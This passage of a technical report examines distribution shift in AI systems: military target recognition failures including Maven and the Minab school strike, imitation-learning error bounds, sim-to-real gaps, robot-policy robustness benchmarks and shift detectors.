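A military recognition system usually compares an image with a library of known vehicles, and the library may lack some vehicles at some angles. Shaya simulated this by training a network on 40 types of vehicle at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, it recognised the other ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a network trained without any 60-degree images. The first network had apparently learned that any image that looked like a 60-degree view must show one of the 30 types it was trained on at that angle.

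The network assigned 89.5% of the images of missing types to one of those 30, which accounted for 98% of its mistakes. With random guessing, the share would have been about 77%. The network recognised the 30 types 68.6% of the time, so testing it only on those would not reveal the problem. Shaya calls the mistakes confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. Since a radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests passing an image to an analyst if the library has no images of a possible match from close to that angle.

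*On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) reports a similar drop when vehicles were off-centre and rotated. A network scored 93% on MSTAR and 41% on images that Milligan calls ATRNet-STAR. The results are preliminary. Milligan wrote the paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and describes it as a work in progress.

A more serious problem is that it is unclear which images Milligan used in the second test. He lists ten military vehicles from MSTAR, but the ATRNet-STAR dataset of Liu and colleagues contains only civilian ones, and he credits the dataset to a 2020 US Air Force report by different people. He also says he used the same trained network in both tests, although the first covered seven classes and the second covered ten, including four that were not in the first. The 52-point drop is therefore weak evidence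 about offset and rotation. Shaya's experiments are also the work of one author, but they are more convincing because they change one condition at a time, repeat each run three times and come with public code.

Sonar has the same difficulty. In *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, Gerg and Monga (2022) tested networks on sonar images with focusing errors and on real targets they had inserted into unfamiliar backgrounds. The changes caused the networks to make errors, although human operators could read the images easily. Many of the networks relied almost entirely on coarse patterns of light and dark. Gerg and Monga suggest this reliance may help explain why engineers sometimes have to retrain a network completely after changing a sonar.

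### The US Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a target recognition test in which a change of view had a similar effect. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident. A rule to act only on labels with at least 90% confidence might have let most of the mistakes through.

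This account rests entirely on the remarks of one official, who did not give the number of images or explain how the program calculated its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his description doesn't show which of them caused the failure. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, March 2026) describes the result as coming from "real conditions", but Defense One describes a test of experimental software.

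Simpson blamed the training data. A carmaker can photograph more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph another country's missiles from every angle, so it may have many overhead images of them and almost none from the side. Developers can fill the gaps with artificial images, though Liu and colleagues note that simulated radar images differ from real ones in backgrounds, noise and reflections.

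### Maven's accuracy in bad weather

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar and other intelligence to help staff choose targets. According to the Air Force Times version of Livingstone's article, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These Pentagon figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they describe the system as it was in 2024 or earlier. There seem to be no newer public figures.

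The comparison omits the analysts' accuracy in bad conditions. The 60% also depends on how much bad weather the test included. Suppose Maven scored 30% in bad conditions and these made up a fifth of the test. It would need 67.5% in good conditions to average 60%. In a winter when half the images were taken in bad conditions, the same software would average about 49%.

### False alarms when targets are rare

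An accuracy figure does not distinguish missed targets from harmless objects that the software labels as targets. Sensitivity is the share of targets that it flags, and specificity is the share of other objects that it correctly leaves alone. Together with the frequency of targets, they determine precision, the share of alarms that are real. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an alarm is real:

odds after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

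The camera that sorted drones from birds had a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, so each alarm multiplied the odds that an object was a drone by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Prior shift lowered the camera's precision by reducing the odds before the alarm. When half the objects were drones, an alarm raised the odds from 1:1 to 19:1, giving a precision of 95%. When 1% were drones, it raised the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, giving a precision of about 16%.

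To get back to 95% precision when 1% of objects are targets, the software would have to flag no more than about one harmless object in 2,000, instead of one in 20. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take a test on about 6,000 harmless objects with no false alarms. MSTAR's standard test has 3,203 images, all of vehicles.

A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. Two alarms for the same object would then multiply the odds that it is a target by 19 twice, for a precision of 78%. But if a shadow or a patch of ground caused the first false alarm, another picture of the same place will probably cause a second. In the worst case, precision stays at 16% no matter how many pictures the sensor takes.

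### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Opponents can also change how a target looks. Photographs that appeared in 2026 show Russian military trucks with zebra-like stripes. Radio Tavisupleba, the Georgian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, links the stripes to a Ukrainian campaign of drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front line. Some of the drones can use AI to find vehicles, though Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, says a human authorises every strike.

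Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster that a network learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with each label. Forest green and the letter Z, which Russian forces have painted on vehicles, would be useful clues in training pictures from Ukraine. Stripes on a truck could confuse some optical systems if the training pictures did not include any. This is a covariate shift, because the stripes change the image but the correct label is still "truck".

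Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, also thought the paint could work, but perhaps not for long. Developers could retrain the network on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but the Russians could then change the pattern and the developers would have to retrain it again. The Russians may already be changing the pattern, since one recent photograph shows a truck with black and white waves. Brave1 says its side is constantly adapting too, but would not give details.

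Both experts described what paint could do, but neither they nor Brave1 gave measurements of its effect on a drone. Stripes may also make a truck easier for a person to see, so they are a risk if an operator is watching the video. In 2023 Russian crews tried another disguise, laying car tyres on the wings of expensive aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models would have difficulty recognising such an aircraft.

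A developer could respond by training a network to ignore paint and accept a wider range of shapes. De Cubber cautioned that a network trained to find military buses should not label school buses as military. Broader recognition would detect more disguised targets but also mistake more civilian vehicles for targets. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles involved the same trade-off.

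Ordinary camouflage is also a problem. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought the technology suited large offensives against targets in the open. Fixed military sites are often in the open, but a system that selects them from a database depends on the database being up to date.

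### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead.

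The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. US records still described the site as military.

The site's description was an input that was assumed to be correct. The coordinates stayed the same while the correct label for them changed, which is a concept shift. A more accurate missile could not have corrected the outdated label.

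Records like this become less reliable with age. If, for illustration, one military site in 1,000 changed to civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 military sites would have about seven wrong records after seven years and about 20 after 20 years. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the New York Times reported that the US had used seven-year-old images of Minab, and some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

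### Reported and official findings on Minab

Most of the public explanation comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who told Bloomberg about a series of smaller failures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. The Decoder adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years late.

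The officials also blamed time pressure. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the civilian harm prevention team at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. A review might not have found the mistake, but it would have included mapping the civilian buildings nearby.

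Official findings are fewer. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission concluded that the US had not taken every practical step to check whether the school was a military target, a failure it considered worse than negligence. The report is not binding but could support later cases in international courts, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

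The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In October the investigation was officially continuing, but sources told Bloomberg that officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The US still had not given a cause by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic.

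### What is unknown about AI's role

The Los Angeles Times account says the school's location went into Maven with its old military classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which Air Force Times says helped rank targets. How much the software contributed to this recommendation is not public. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

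There is also no public evidence that image recognition software examined the building and mistook it for a base, so Maven's 60% accuracy at identifying objects does little to explain the strike. The Decoder's headline says the military missed "a note saying one was a school", but its article describes a note about changes to the site, in a tool that did not send data to the target database. If Maven drew only on that database, it could not have used the note.

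The British defence institute RUSI, in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, considers it almost certain that AI tools played some part in the planning but attributes the strike to human error over old data. That is the most likely explanation of where the mistake began, but it doesn't explain why nobody caught it. The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though why they expected this is unclear. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if both claims are true, staff who believed the software was checking the records would have had less reason to check them themselves.

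Central Command could also have requested target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is not known whether Central Command did so. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. Nobody has said publicly whether it can access records outside the main database, which partly determines whether it would have flagged the school.

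## Learned controllers and errors that compound over time

Each action a learned controller takes changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. A mistake can therefore affect later decisions, and the controller can create its own distribution shift even if the road, the weather and the sensors are exactly as they were in training. By contrast, when target recognition software mislabels an image, the mistake does not change the next image it receives.

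### How a controller leaves its training data

Imitation learning trains a controller to copy an expert's actions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record what the expert observed and did, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. Researchers call the resulting rule a policy.

Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who always stays within 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane. When the network drives, a small steering error takes the car 30 centimetres off centre. The recordings contain no examples from there, so the next steering command is likely to be worse and may take the car 50 centimetres off. This is covariate shift caused by the controller's own errors. Training on a very good driver can make the problem worse, because the recordings don't show how to recover from drifting.

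### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much these errors can cost. For a task of T steps, in which each step costs between 0 and 1, they proved that

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π\* is the expert. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

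The bound covers the worst case, in which one mistake takes the policy into unfamiliar states and it never recovers. A mistake can happen at any of T steps, with an average probability of ε, and can spoil up to T steps, so the bound is T²ε. If ε is 0.0001 and T is 1,000, the bound is 100 spoiled steps. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the expected number of spoiled steps would be Tε, or 0.1.

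If mistakes were permanent and equally likely at every step, the policy would lose about 48 of the 1,000 steps on average. About 90% of runs would contain no mistake, and the others would lose about half their steps. A tester who watched ten runs would have a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the quadratic growth occurs. In it, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With the same ε and T, their formula gives about 47 mistakes.

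They also show when the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, if ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. If an expert driver could always recover from a wrong turn of the wheel within five steps, u would be at most 5 and the bound would be 0.5. If the wrong turn sent the car off a bridge, u could be as large as T, and the bound would again grow with the square of T.

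### DAgger

To get a low error rate in the situations a policy reaches, developers need training data from those situations. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects this data in rounds.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert says what the correct action would have been in each situation it reached.
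3. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat the last two steps, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A linear controller steered five times a second from 25 × 19 pixel images, and a human expert supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With behaviour cloning, extra laps by the expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all very similar. The kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of DAgger, or about 50 minutes of driving.

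In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the correct actions for those positions, and later policies learned to escape.

DAgger's main drawback is the expert time it requires. The theoretical guarantee needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, although far fewer were enough in the racing game. The labels may also be less accurate than ordinary demonstrations, because the expert has to judge the right steering for a vehicle that isn't responding to them. Early policies also have to run while they still perform badly. The game returns a kart that falls off the track to the middle, but a real car would need a safety driver.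 Letting the expert control some of the steps in early rounds reduces this risk, but the training data then includes fewer of the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

### Stable and unstable dynamics

Whether a small error matters depends on what the system does with it. Let x(t) be a vehicle's distance from its intended path at step t, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e

where a is the share of the old error that remains after one step and e is the new error added. If a is 0.9 and e is constant, x settles at e/(1 − 0.9), or 10e. A policy that adds 1 centimetre of error at every step would stay within 10 centimetres of the path. If a is 1.1, an initial error of 1 centimetre grows about 117-fold in 50 steps, to 1.17 metres, even if the policy makes no further errors.

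The value of *a* depends on both the machine and its controller. The camera mount with the wrong motor model was stable by itself, and only its controller's corrections could make it swing. A good controller can also stabilize an unstable machine, such as a robot that would otherwise fall over.

Ross and Bagnell's bound does not capture this difference well because it counts each action as either right or wrong. That suits a controller that presses buttons, but a network that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly. An angle of 4.01 degrees instead of 4 would count as a mistake, so the error rate ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless, even for an excellent driver.

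### Exponential growth in a stable system

It would be reasonable to expect imitation to be safe on a machine that is stable by itself. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that it may not be. Their main result assumes the following:

- States and actions are continuous quantities, and the learner does not know the machine's exact dynamics.
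- The machine is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially.
- The expert's actions vary smoothly with the state and involve no randomness.
- The learner has only recordings of the expert, and cannot try out actions or ask for more labels.
- The learned policy is smooth and responds only to the current state. It may add random noise, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state.

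They constructed a set of problems that meet these conditions. With n demonstrations, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's data to about εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. But whatever learning method the developers choose, the error in deployment on at least one problem in the set is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴεₙ, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Here H is the number of steps, and the factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 after 50 steps and 17,000 after 200. More demonstrations make εₙ smaller but do not slow this growth.

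The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. The state can vary in two directions, but near the target the demonstrations vary in only one. Both machines and both experts behave identically in that direction, so the learner can't identify its machine from the demonstrations. In the other direction, the machines need opposite corrections.

Let k be the strength of the policy's response to a small error in the direction missing from the demonstrations. With one setting of the construction, each step multiplies that error by 1.125 + k on the first machine and by k − 0.969 on the second. The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires k to be between −2.125 and −0.125 on the first machine and between −0.031 and 1.969 on the second. These ranges do not overlap, so every k makes the error grow on at least one machine.

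Taking no action would be safe on both machines, but it would not imitate the expert. On one machine, a coupling between the two directions maintains stability when no action is taken. The experts' demonstrated actions cancel this coupling, so a policy that copies them faithfully makes the machine lose that stability. The initial error comes from a separate region of the state space, where the expert's actions follow a complicated function that the learner can only approximate.

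Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on one of these systems. As training continued, the networks' error on held-out expert data fell while their error in use rose. The system's own stability limited the effect of random actions, so they did better than any of the learned policies. A developer who checked only the held-out data would have thought the policies were improving.

The theorem proves that such systems exist, not that a particular robot is one of them. It is still good reason not to treat low training error on a stable machine as proof of safety. The result is stronger for machines that are unstable on their own. The growth factor is then 2ᴴ, which passes 1,000 in ten steps, and no policy can avoid it in every case if the learner has only ordinary recordings of the expert.

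### What escapes the result

Relaxing any of the restrictions on the policy can defeat the construction. In a simpler, one-dimensional system, each step multiplies the error by the same unknown factor, either 1.1 or −1.1. A smooth policy with a fixed response fails for one of the two factors. A policy that can change with time can apply the correction for 1.1 at one step and the correction for −1.1 at the next. If the first correction is wrong, the error grows to 2.2 times its original size, and the second correction removes it.

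Randomness also works if it depends on the state. A policy that chooses between the two corrections at random has a 50% chance of removing the error at each step. Each wrong choice more than doubles the error, but the chance of ten in a row is less than one in 1,000. A non-smooth policy can also succeed by switching between the corrections according to the size of the error.

Better information can also keep errors from growing exponentially. Even plain behaviour cloning avoids this growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the developers know the machine's dynamics, they can reject any policy that would make it unstable.

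The clock, the random choice and the switching rule are mathematical illustrations that may not be desirable in a real vehicle, but some common methods share their properties. In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, had smaller errors than ordinary cloning. Predicting several actions at a time reduced the errors further.

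### Action chunking

In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why this helps. Feedback normally corrects errors, but here the policy reacts to it in faulty ways that make the errors grow. Chunking makes the policy react less often.

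Suppose a machine left to itself loses 10% of any error at each step, and the policy's reaction to an error doubles it. If the policy reacts at every step, the error is multiplied by 2 × 0.9, or 1.8, each time. If it reacts only once per seven-step chunk, the error shrinks between reactions and is multiplied by 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, per chunk, so it gradually dies away. A policy that quadrupled the error would need chunks of 14 steps. The chunk length needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the policy multiplies the error.

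Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that, with long enough chunks on a stable machine, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the task lasts. The proof assumes that the policy's predicted actions would stabilise some model of the machine, though that model doesn't have to be accurate.

One experiment tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool. The networks learned from 100 successful runs by an expert policy. The experiment varied how many actions each network predicted and how many the arm carried out before the next observation. Carrying out more actions at a time raised the success rate much more than predicting more did, but the success rate fell again when the arm carried out too many at a time. At 20 actions a second, an arm that carries out 32 actions at a time gets no new observations for 1.6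 seconds.

The experiment also helps to rule out two other explanations for why chunking works. The networks received the full state of the simulation, so chunking did not have to compensate for information missing from the observations. The expert always acted the same way in the same state, so chunking also did not have to help the policy follow one of several strategies consistently.

Chunking helped the arm but severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The arm's policy commanded positions for its hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the joints to reach them, which made the system stable. The runner had no such controller. Chunking that works on one machine may therefore fail on another, even if the learned part is the same.

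### Adding noise to demonstrations

Inherently unstable machines need different training data. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carried them out, but recorded the actions the expert had intended. The noise pushes the machine off its usual path, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. DAgger also collects examples of recovery, but adding noise takes only one round of data collection and doesn't require a half-trained policy to control the machine.

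They proved that the error during deployment then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, instead of exponentially, if the machine and the policies behave smoothly and the expert can keep the machine stable.

Half of the recordings in the main version of the method contain no noise. When an action consists of many numbers, the random noise added to it almost always has about the same total size, so the noisy runs can surround the expert's usual path without ever following it. A policy trained only on noisy runs could therefore be accurate around the path but not on it.

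On HalfCheetah, where actions range from −1 to 1, policies improved as the noise increased to about 0.4. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one made performance collapse. On a simulated humanoid, too much noise made the expert fall over, so the researchers limited it. Adding noise was more reliable on the humanoid than DAgger, which sometimes collected data from poor early policies.

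All these tests were in simulation, and the experts were trained policies, so random changes to their actions endangered no one. Such changes would be less safe with a surgeon or a test pilot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

### The sim-to-real gap

Noise and DAgger both prepare a policy for situations that it creates itself, on a machine that still responds as it did in training. When a policy trained in a simulator moves to real hardware, the machine's response changes too. Developers use simulators because a simulated robot can get years of practice in a few days and fall over thousands of times without damage. The difference between the simulator and the physical world, called the sim-to-real gap, can change both a and e in the equation x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e.

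Friction is one cause of the shift between training and deployment. Suppose a controller applies a torque of 5 newton-metres to a robot's joint for each degree of error. In a simulator without friction, the joint eventually reaches its target. If friction in the real joint can resist 2 newton-metres, the joint may stop up to 0.4 degrees from its target, which moves the end of a metre-long arm by 7 millimetres. Friction also changes with temperature and wear, so a friction value that is correct for a new robot may be wrong a year later.

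Delay is another cause of compounding errors. Ingenuity's designers had to choose between a fast response and tolerance of timing errors. Training in a simulator without delay, however, favours the fastest response, so the controller may oscillate on a real robot whose measurements arrive late.

Sensor noise causes problems when a controller calculates one quantity from another, as many do when they estimate speed from the difference between successive positions. If a sensor takes 100 readings a second and each has a random error of 1 millimetre, the typical error in the estimated speed is about 14 centimetres per second. This error would not appear in a simulator that supplies exact positions.

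Contact is especially hard to simulate. When a robot's finger touches an object, the force between them rises from zero to a large value over a tiny distance. Simulators often approximate this by treating surfaces as stiff springs or letting solid objects overlap slightly. A small error in the simulated shape or position can turn a successful grasp into a failed one. For example, a finger 1 millimetre too high may miss the edge of a card. Sensitivity coefficients are of little use here because the outcome changes abruptly, as a classifier's output does at the boundary between two classes.

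Training can widen the gap between simulated and real performance by rewarding behaviour that works only because of a fault in the simulator. If simulated feet grip too well, a robot may learn a fast way of turning that would make it slip on a real floor. More training in the same simulator could improve its score while making it perform worse on real floors. Developers can reduce this risk by varying friction, delay and other simulator properties during training, a method called domain randomisation.

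### Robot policies under changed conditions

Some recent tests change a robot's surroundings within a simulator. Many test vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for these models, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its four parts are Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The best policies now complete more than 98% of the standard tasks.

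*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes these tasks in seven ways. *DIVA* (2026), which evaluates its own method on the test, counts 10,030 variants. Some move the camera or change the arm's starting pose. Others add distracting objects, displace the target, or reword the instruction, for example by replacing "pick up" with "grasp" (*Libra-VLA*, 2026). Under the official rules, policies train only on the standard demonstrations and attempt each variant once.

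The table shows success rates from *LIBERO-Plus* for OpenVLA, an openly available model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of it. MCF-Proto is a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changes | Variants | OpenVLA (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | MCF-Proto (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 0.8 | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 1,550 | 3.5 | 31.9 | 66.0 |
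| Wording of instruction | 1,537 | 23.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 8.1 | 88.7 | 98.3 |
| Background | 1,076 | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 15.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 28.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT predicts actions in chunks, which may explain part of its advantage over OpenVLA. The two models also differ in other ways, and the test does not separate the effects of these differences.

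For both newer models, changes in geometry were harder than changes in appearance. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* attributes this to the fixed coordinates in which most policies express their movements. When the camera or the arm starts somewhere else, the same goal may require a very different movement. If a camera one metre above a table tilts by 5 degrees, its view shifts by about 9 centimetres, enough to miss a cup. The camera's position is an assumed input, so moving the camera causes a concept shift if the policy cannot infer the position from the image. MCF-Proto instead expresses movements in a local frame of reference that it derives from each observation, and its biggest gains were for changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose.

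Other models have different weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that completed 98.2% of the standard tasks and 96.2% of those with a changed starting pose, far more than MCF-Proto. But it completed only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model's success rate fell by less than 2 percentage points when the lighting, background or sensor noise changed, but it fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera was moved.

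That model still came fourth of 14 in an overall comparison, so overall scores are a poor guide for anyone whose camera might move. The scores also depend on the method of averaging. The comparison gives OpenVLA-OFT 71.4%, which matches a simple average of the seven rates in the table, while *LIBERO-Plus* gives it 69.6%, which matches an average weighted by the number of variants. Small differences in a single row also mean little, because with about 1,500 attempts at a success rate of 80%, chance alone could move the result by about 2 points in either direction.

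### Memorised tasks

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which introduces another modified version of the benchmark, concludes that standard scores above 90% mostly reflect mappings memorised from the training set. A policy could score highly by recognising a familiar scene and repeating the movement that went with it. A classifier that recognises a tank by the grass under it relies on the same kind of shortcut.

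The detailed results for rewording partly support this. In LIBERO's Goal tasks, the objects and their arrangement stay the same, so the policy needs the instruction to know what to do. OpenVLA-OFT completed 53.2% of the reworded Goal tasks, compared with 99.0% of the reworded Object tasks, where a policy can infer more from the scene. A policy that ignored the instruction would lose nothing from rewording if it could infer the task from the scene, so a high score for rewording is weak evidence that a policy understands language. A better test would keep the scene the same and change the instruction to a different task.

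However, memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. OpenVLA-OFT completed 74.2% of the tasks with changed layouts, so it must have adapted to some of the changes, unless many were too small to affect the movement required.

The baseline for a score also matters. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy with its own performance in unchanged conditions. By that measure, the *ΔWAM* policy lost about 40 points when the layout changed, while the model that failed with a moved camera lost only 21, although their success rates with the changed layout were 9 points apart. The loss better measures sensitivity to the change, but the final success rate should matter more to a buyer who knows that the layout will vary.

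LIBERO-Plus assigns each variant to one kind of change, but a robot in a new kitchen would encounter a different camera position, lighting and layout all at once. If the effects were independent, and OpenVLA-OFT never failed in standard conditions, its success rate under all three changes would be 0.564 × 0.887 × 0.742, or about 37%. The changes may interact, so the true rate could be higher or lower. On a real arm, differences in friction, delay and contact would add to these changes.

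## Detecting that conditions have changed

A robot arm whose camera has moved will keep attempting its task unless a separate check, called a detector, shows that conditions have changed. A detector compares a measured quantity with its normal values and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real changes but causes more false alarms. At any threshold, a detector misses changes that don't affect the quantity it measures. Detectors differ mainly in the information they need, which may be a list of limits, a model's predictions, a batch of recent inputs or the correct answers.

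### Envelope checks

An envelope check compares conditions with the limits of the operating envelope. It raises an alarm unless

aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ

for every condition xᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the tested limits. If engineers tested an underwater vehicle in water between 5 and 25 degrees, a reading of 2 degrees would trigger an alarm. The check needs no training data, and the alarm identifies the condition responsible.

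Checking operating conditions against set limits works only when somebody knows the limits. A timer could have warned the crew of the Patriot battery at Dhahran, but nobody had worked out the 20-hour limit it needed. The check also needs a working sensor for each condition. Each condition can be within its own limit while the combination is untested, such as a cold night. Engineers can't test every combination, because ten conditions with three levels each produce 59,049 of them.

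### The innovation test

A state estimator allows a more general check, because it predicts each measurement before receiving it. Let ν be the innovation and S the variance the filter expects it to have. The test calculates

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

which for a single measurement is just ν²/S. In the earlier sonar example, the prediction had a variance of 4 and the sonar 16, so S is 20, and an innovation of 5 metres gives a d² of 1.25. If the filter's model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-square distribution. It then exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time for one measurement, or 5.99 for two.

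With two measurements, S is a matrix that also includes how their errors vary together. Suppose a satellite receiver gives east and north positions whose innovations are typically 5 metres and have a correlation of 0.8. An innovation of 8 metres east and 8 north gives a d² of 2.8, which passes. An innovation of 8 metres east and 8 south gives 25.6, which fails because the two errors usually have the same sign. Separate checks on each direction would pass both innovations because they ignore the correlation.

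The test can reject good data if the model is wrong. For two measurements, the chance that d² exceeds a threshold c is exp(−c/2), which is 5% when c is 5.99. If the innovations are twice as large as S implies, d² is four times as large, and the chance becomes exp(−5.99/8), or 47%. The filter then discards almost half of its good measurements. As on Hakuto-R, each rejection leaves the estimate uncorrected, which makes further rejections more likely.

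A failed test doesn't show whether the sensor or the model is at fault. Summing d² over several readings gives a better check of the model. If innovations are 1.5 times as large as expected, a single pair of measurements fails the test 26% of the time. The sum over ten independent pairs, which has a 95% threshold of 31.4, fails about 83% of the time.

An error that grows slowly can pass every test. Suppose a false satellite signal shifts the apparent position by a further 0.5 metres at each reading, and the filter moves its estimate by 0.2 of each innovation. The innovation settles at 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 metres. If the innovation variance S is 20, d² is only 2.5²/20, or 0.31. After 100 readings the estimate is 48 metres off, and the filter has rejected no readings.

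### Two-sample tests

A detector for an image classifier has to compare recent inputs with those from training, because the classifier doesn't predict its next input. A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

For a single number, such as the brightness of an image, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

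Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of training images with a brightness of z or less, and F_q(z) is the same share for recent images. If 30% of training images but 70% of recent ones have a brightness of 100 or less, the gap at z = 100 is 0.4. To be significant at the 5% level, a gap must be at least about 0.27 with 50 images in each set and about 0.43 with 20, so the test detects this change with 50 images but not with 20.

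Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, such as

κ(x, x̃) = exp(−‖x − x̃‖²/σ)

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (average κ within training) + (average κ within recent) − 2 × (average κ between them)

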